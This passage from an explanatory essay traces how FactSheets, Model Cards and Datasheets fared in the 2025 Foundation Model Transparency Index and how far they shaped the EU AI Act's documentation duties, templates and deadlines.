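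IBM's lineage category and the template's training data section have fared much worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 100 items of public information about their main models. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned four of the five points for describing the safeguards they had trained into their models, and three of the five for risks. Neither earned any of the five points for the properties of the training data, or any of the nine for the computing power used.

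Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that system cards, once minor supplements to technical papers, have become part of how companies answer to the public for their models. This gives companies a reason to write at length about safety, but less reason to reveal training data, because doing so can expose them to copyright lawsuits.

Datasheets led to shorter summaries called data cards. Mahima Pushkarna, Andrew Zaldivar and Oddur Kjartansson proposed a version at Google in 2022. Zaldivar had also co-written the model cards paper, so data cards probably draw on both datasheets and model cards. A data card is quicker to read than answers to about 50 questions, but writing one may involve less of the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted from dataset creators.

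FactSheets became commercial software. The product that Dobrin announced in 2020 is now part of watsonx.governance, IBM's software for overseeing AI inside organisations, where it collects facts about models as staff develop, test and run them. This suits what IBM learned from its studies, since a company knows who its internal readers are. Researchers can download thousands of model cards, but they can't see the FactSheets a bank keeps internally, so nobody can fairly compare how well people fill in the two.

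In 2019 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, began ABOUT ML, a project that drew on datasheets, model cards and FactSheets to develop shared guidance on documenting machine learning. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, another co-author of the model cards paper, and Jingying Yang described the project. Piorkowski and colleagues cite it alongside the three original proposals, which suggests that it became another option and did not replace them.

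### IBM's transparency score

IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the latest edition on the project's website. This is the highest score any company has received. The 13 companies in the index averaged 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model. For example, it revealed that Granite 3 8B had cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Only one other company, Writer, published the cost of its model. IBM invented FactSheets and came first in the index, but that doesn't show that FactSheets were the reason for its ranking.

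The index, however, scores public disclosure. A company gets a point for publishing a piece of information, whether or not it helps anyone choose or use a model. It gets no points for a thorough FactSheet that it doesn't publish, even if the FactSheet prevents a serious mistake.

The fall in the average is also hard to interpret, because Wan and colleagues changed the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same. Some became stricter: a company could previously earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it trained the model to have. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but left them out in 2025. IBM's score rose despite the stricter test, which is impressive, but the cause can't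 be determined from the score alone.

Companies that prepared their own reports for the index also scored much higher. The seven that did so, including IBM, averaged about 54 points (47 without IBM). The researchers had to search for information on the other six, which averaged 25. Companies with more to disclose may have been more willing to take part, so the reports don't necessarily explain the whole gap. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

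Wan and colleagues offer a commercial explanation for the high scores. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and testing. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored only 39, so having such customers doesn't guarantee a high score. Still, IBM's researchers predicted in 2018 that customers would favour suppliers who disclosed more, and the index supports that prediction better than it supports any particular form of documentation.

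## How did they enter laws and standards?

Arnold and colleagues at IBM expected customers, more than governments, to make FactSheets common. They wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first, because suppliers and customers still had to agree on the questions and an extra burden might hold back innovation. They predicted that market pressure would then make them a requirement in practice. They thought outside certification might come later, probably only for the highest-stakes uses, business software and the public sector.

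IBM's FactSheets paper based its economic argument on the "market for lemons", George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Such buyers won't pay extra for quality, so good suppliers lose out. A FactSheet would let a careful supplier show buyers that its product is good.

Arnold and colleagues also cite, but don't answer, an objection by Paul Nemitz, who welcomed industry's participation but argued that self-regulation should not stand in the way of law. The objection is strongest where the people at risk aren't the customers. A bank can switch to a supplier that discloses more, but a loan applicant has no say in which model the bank uses.

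The European Union legislated before the market had made AI documentation standard practice. Its AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, six years after IBM's proposal, and makes some documentation compulsory. Much of this resembles what FactSheets, Model Cards and Datasheets ask for, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence, since anyone inspecting an AI system needs much of the same information. A text that names any of the three, or drafters who cite them, is better evidence.

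### Where EU texts name the documents

The clearest case is Recital 89 of the EU AI Act, where lawmakers encourage developers of free and open-source components to use "widely adopted documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets". Recitals explain a law's purpose but impose no duties of their own. Because the two names appear together, they almost certainly refer to the formats that Mitchell, Gebru and their colleagues proposed.

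The recital does not mention FactSheets, which is unsurprising because companies mostly use them internally. It excludes general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The lawmakers' phrase "widely adopted" fits part of IBM's forecast, since voluntary use came before official recognition, but the lawmakers recognized Model Cards and Datasheets rather than FactSheets.

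Annex IV of the EU AI Act is binding, and it uses the word "datasheets". It lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation that a provider must prepare for a high-risk system. Point 2(d) covers "the data requirements in terms of datasheets", which describe the training methods and the training data. The provider must explain where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them.

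Annex IV overlaps with the datasheet questions on composition, collection and preprocessing. It doesn't explicitly cover consent, crowdworkers' pay or who will maintain the dataset, and it adds training methods, which belong in a model card. Its use of the word "datasheets" probably comes from "Datasheets for Datasets", but the wording alone can't prove it, because engineers used the word long before 2018. A provider could also comply without using the paper's questions.

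Model cards also appear in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which providers of general-purpose models use to summarise their training data. In it, the Commission asks providers to link to other public documentation "such as the model card", where it exists. The Commission thus treats model cards as an established practice but does not require them.

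### Did datasheets shape the training data summary?

According to *Sufficiently detailed* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024), the European Parliament proposed the duty to publish this summary after organisations representing authors and other rightsholders raised copyright concerns about AI training. Warso and Keller worked at Open Future and Gahntz at the Mozilla Foundation, which both campaign for openness online. The three drew up a blueprint for the summary a year before the official template appeared, and said they were building on datasheets, data cards and other work on documenting data.

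The Commission's notice attributes the template to a consultation that drew over 430 responses and to later comments from 111 stakeholders, including civil society groups. It does not credit the blueprint or datasheets.

The two texts nevertheless have a good deal in common. The Act's explanation of the summary singles out copyright holders. Warso and colleagues argued that it should also serve data protection, research, non-discrimination, linguistic diversity, competition and consumers, and the Commission's notice covers all of these. In the passage on research, both texts contain the words "critically evaluate the implications and limitations of". The Commission's staff probably used the blueprint or something derived from it, though they may have found the phrase in a consultation response or another common source.

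The forms are less alike, though both group the data by source and include a list of the websites that supplied the most material. The blueprint set the cut-off for each type of data at the top 5% of domains or 100,000 domains, with weights. The Commission chose the top 10%, and for small and medium-sized companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

The Commission left out much of what the blueprint shared with datasheets. Providers don't have to report any ethical review, how they recruited and checked the people who labelled the data, how preprocessing changed the data, or each dataset's share of the total. They give the total amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For data licensed from rightsholders, they need only confirm that they have such licences and tick the types of media.

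The Commission says these limits are meant to balance transparency with the protection of trade secrets. IBM had let suppliers answer "proprietary" for the same reason, but the Commission decides in advance which details a company may withhold. Datasheets therefore influenced the official template indirectly at most, and the template leaves out most of their distinctive questions.

### Documentation for general-purpose models

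The public summary is only one of the documents that Article 53 requires from providers of general-purpose models. Annex XI and Annex XII list the minimum contents of two others, which have much smaller audiences:

| Document | Main contents | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI documentation | Design, training, data, computing power and energy use; for models with systemic risk, also test results and attempts to make the model fail | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
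| Annex XII documentation | Intended tasks, architecture, inputs and outputs, integration, type and origin of the data | Companies that build the model into their own systems |
| Public summary | Sources and processing of the training data | Everyone |

"Systemic risk" is the risk that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare the first two documents, but must still publish the summary.

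Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which combines Annexes XI and XII in one model documentation form. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", the companies that build on the model. For example, the AI Office can obtain the exact number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), while the other two get one of eight ranges.

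The form covers intended uses, licences, architecture and the origin of the data, much as a model card does, but the drafters mention neither model cards nor datasheets. It has no field for test results. Article 53 requires providers to document "the results of [the model's] evaluation", but Annex XI lists results only for models with systemic risk, which a separate chapter of the code covers. A provider of any other model can therefore complete the form without reporting any error rates, either overall or for separate groups of people.

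The form is also weaker on bias than a model card. It recommends 200 words on how the provider dealt with identifiable biases in the training data, and only authorities are meant to see this text. A company building a recruitment tool on the model would not receive it automatically. The company could request further information it needs to understand the model's limitations, and the provider would normally have to reply within 14 days. The public has no such right, though the code encourages providers to consider publishing some of the information.

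The code requires providers to update the form when the model changes and to keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release, a rule that resembles IBM's plan for permanent FactSheets.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including IBM, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. IBM had imagined a voluntary period followed by firmer requirements. Here, both exist at once, because companies must comply with the rules but can choose how. Providers can rely on the code until a harmonised standard (an officially recognised European technical standard) is published.

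### High-risk systems and FactSheets

The rules for high-risk systems are closer to IBM's proposal, because Annex IV covers the whole system, including its hardware, its user interface and how its software components feed into each other.

Point 8 of Annex IV also requires a copy of the "EU declaration of conformity", in which the provider declares that the system meets the Act's requirements. IBM modelled FactSheets on the supplier's declaration of conformity, but FactSheets and the Act probably each took the idea from product safety, where such declarations were common long before 2018. The Act is closely tied to product safety law. Under Article 11, a provider whose AI system is part of a product already covered by certain EU safety laws prepares one file for both sets of rules.

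Unlike a FactSheet, the EU declaration has legal requirements to conform to. Annex IV also allows for missing technical standards. Providers list the harmonised standards they applied or, if they applied none, describe in detail how they met the requirements.

A comparison of IBM's lineage questions with Annex IV shows how far the resemblance goes:

| IBM's question | Nearest item in Annex IV | Match |
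|---|---|---|
| Which datasets did the supplier use for training? | 2(d): description of the training datasets | Close |
| Did anyone check the quality of the data? | 2(d): data cleaning methods | Partial |
| Did the supplier create the datasets for this purpose or adapt them? | 2(d): how the provider obtained and selected the data | Partial |
| Are the datasets public? | 2(d): origin of the data | Partial |
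| Does each dataset have a datasheet? | 2(d): "datasheets" | Close |
| How did the supplier transform the data? | 2(d): labelling and cleaning | Close |
| Did the supplier use synthetic data, and how did it create them? | 2(d): origin of the data, with no mention of synthetic data | Weak |
| How did the supplier train the models? | 2(a), 2(b) and 2(d): development steps, design choices and training methods | Close |
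| When did the supplier last update the models, and how did performance change? | 1(a), 2(f) and 6: earlier versions, planned changes and changes over the system's life | Partial |
| Did the supplier use prior knowledge or re-weight the data? | 2(b): design choices and assumptions | Partial |

Every question in the table has some counterpart, but only four match closely. Two groups that separately asked what an auditor needs to know would probably overlap about this much, so the table is not evidence that EU lawmakers read IBM's paper.

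Annex IV goes further than IBM by requiring test reports to be "dated and signed by the responsible persons". An engineer who had to sign the report might be less willing to omit a result the way IBM's fictional fingerprint supplier did.

Point 3 comes close to the central idea of model cards. Providers must report the system's accuracy for the "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom they intend it to be used, as well as its overall accuracy. The law therefore requires a form of disaggregated evaluation, although Annex IV doesn't explicitly extend it to combinations of groups, such as darker-skinned women.

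Mitchell and colleagues wanted people affected by a model to be able to read its card, whereas Annex IV documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some high-risk systems. IBM's researchers correctly expected outside checks to focus on high-stakes uses, but they thought the market would bring this about, and in the EU legislation did.

### New templates for the Act

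*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) reviewed existing documentation formats and concluded that none fully met the requirements of the EU AI Act. It found that model cards, FactSheets and related formats did not fully cover a system's life from design to monitoring after release.

FactSheets come closer to meeting Annex IV than this verdict suggests. IBM's list already includes human checks on the output and monitoring for drift. But Annex IV requires a full risk management system and a formal plan for monitoring the product once it is on the market, and IBM's list has no place for either.

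Lucaj and colleagues offer three free templates, one each for data, models and applications. These closely follow the subjects of datasheets, model cards and FactSheets, and the researchers cite all three as sources. The templates refer to each other, so the team responsible for an application doesn't have to describe the training data again. The influence of the three earlier formats is well documented here, but it is influence on a tool for complying with the law, not on the law itself.

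One of their examples is a model that cuts out people's silhouettes from photographs for a system that recommends clothing sizes. Its documentation reports good performance across genders and skin tones but a statistically significant difference between body shapes. Even for the body shapes with the worst results, the average error was smaller than that of a trained person with a tape measure. The researchers still advise testing the complete system because small errors can grow from one component to the next, which is also why IBM wanted to document whole services.

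The team also interviewed 15 people, mostly from industry, about the templates. Eight worried about entering the same information twice, and seven thought that templates covering everything could overwhelm someone responsible for a single task. In response, the researchers colour-coded the items that an application team can copy from the other two documents. Five interviewees found the templates easier to follow than formats such as datasheets, which they considered more abstract.

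These interviews show that practitioners can see a use for the templates, but not that the completed documents would satisfy the law, which only an authority or a notified body could confirm. The researchers recruited some participants through earlier interviewees, so the group may have been unusually interested in documentation.

### Which duties apply now

Most providers of high-risk systems don't yet have to produce this documentation. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved an amendment to the Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, explains that the delay covers the chapter's first three sections, which include the duty to prepare technical documentation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates:

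| Who must prepare documentation | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; already applies |
| Providers of older general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, for uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Providers of high-risk systems covered by EU product safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

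Smaller companies will also have less to write. The original Act already allowed small and medium-sized firms to use a simplified form, and the amended Article 11 extends this to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps. Notified bodies will have to accept the form.

For now, the duties on general-purpose models are the only real test of compulsory documentation, and the early results were poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search had found only five published summaries of training data by 12 January 2026. Many major providers had released updated models by then, but the paper reports that none of those providers had published a summary. Gahntz also co-wrote the 2024 blueprint.

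The search took place before the AI Office could enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so more companies may now comply. The count is still evidence against IBM's forecast, because most providers were not disclosing this kind of information even though customers had been able to demand it for more than seven years and a legal duty without penalties had been in place for five months.
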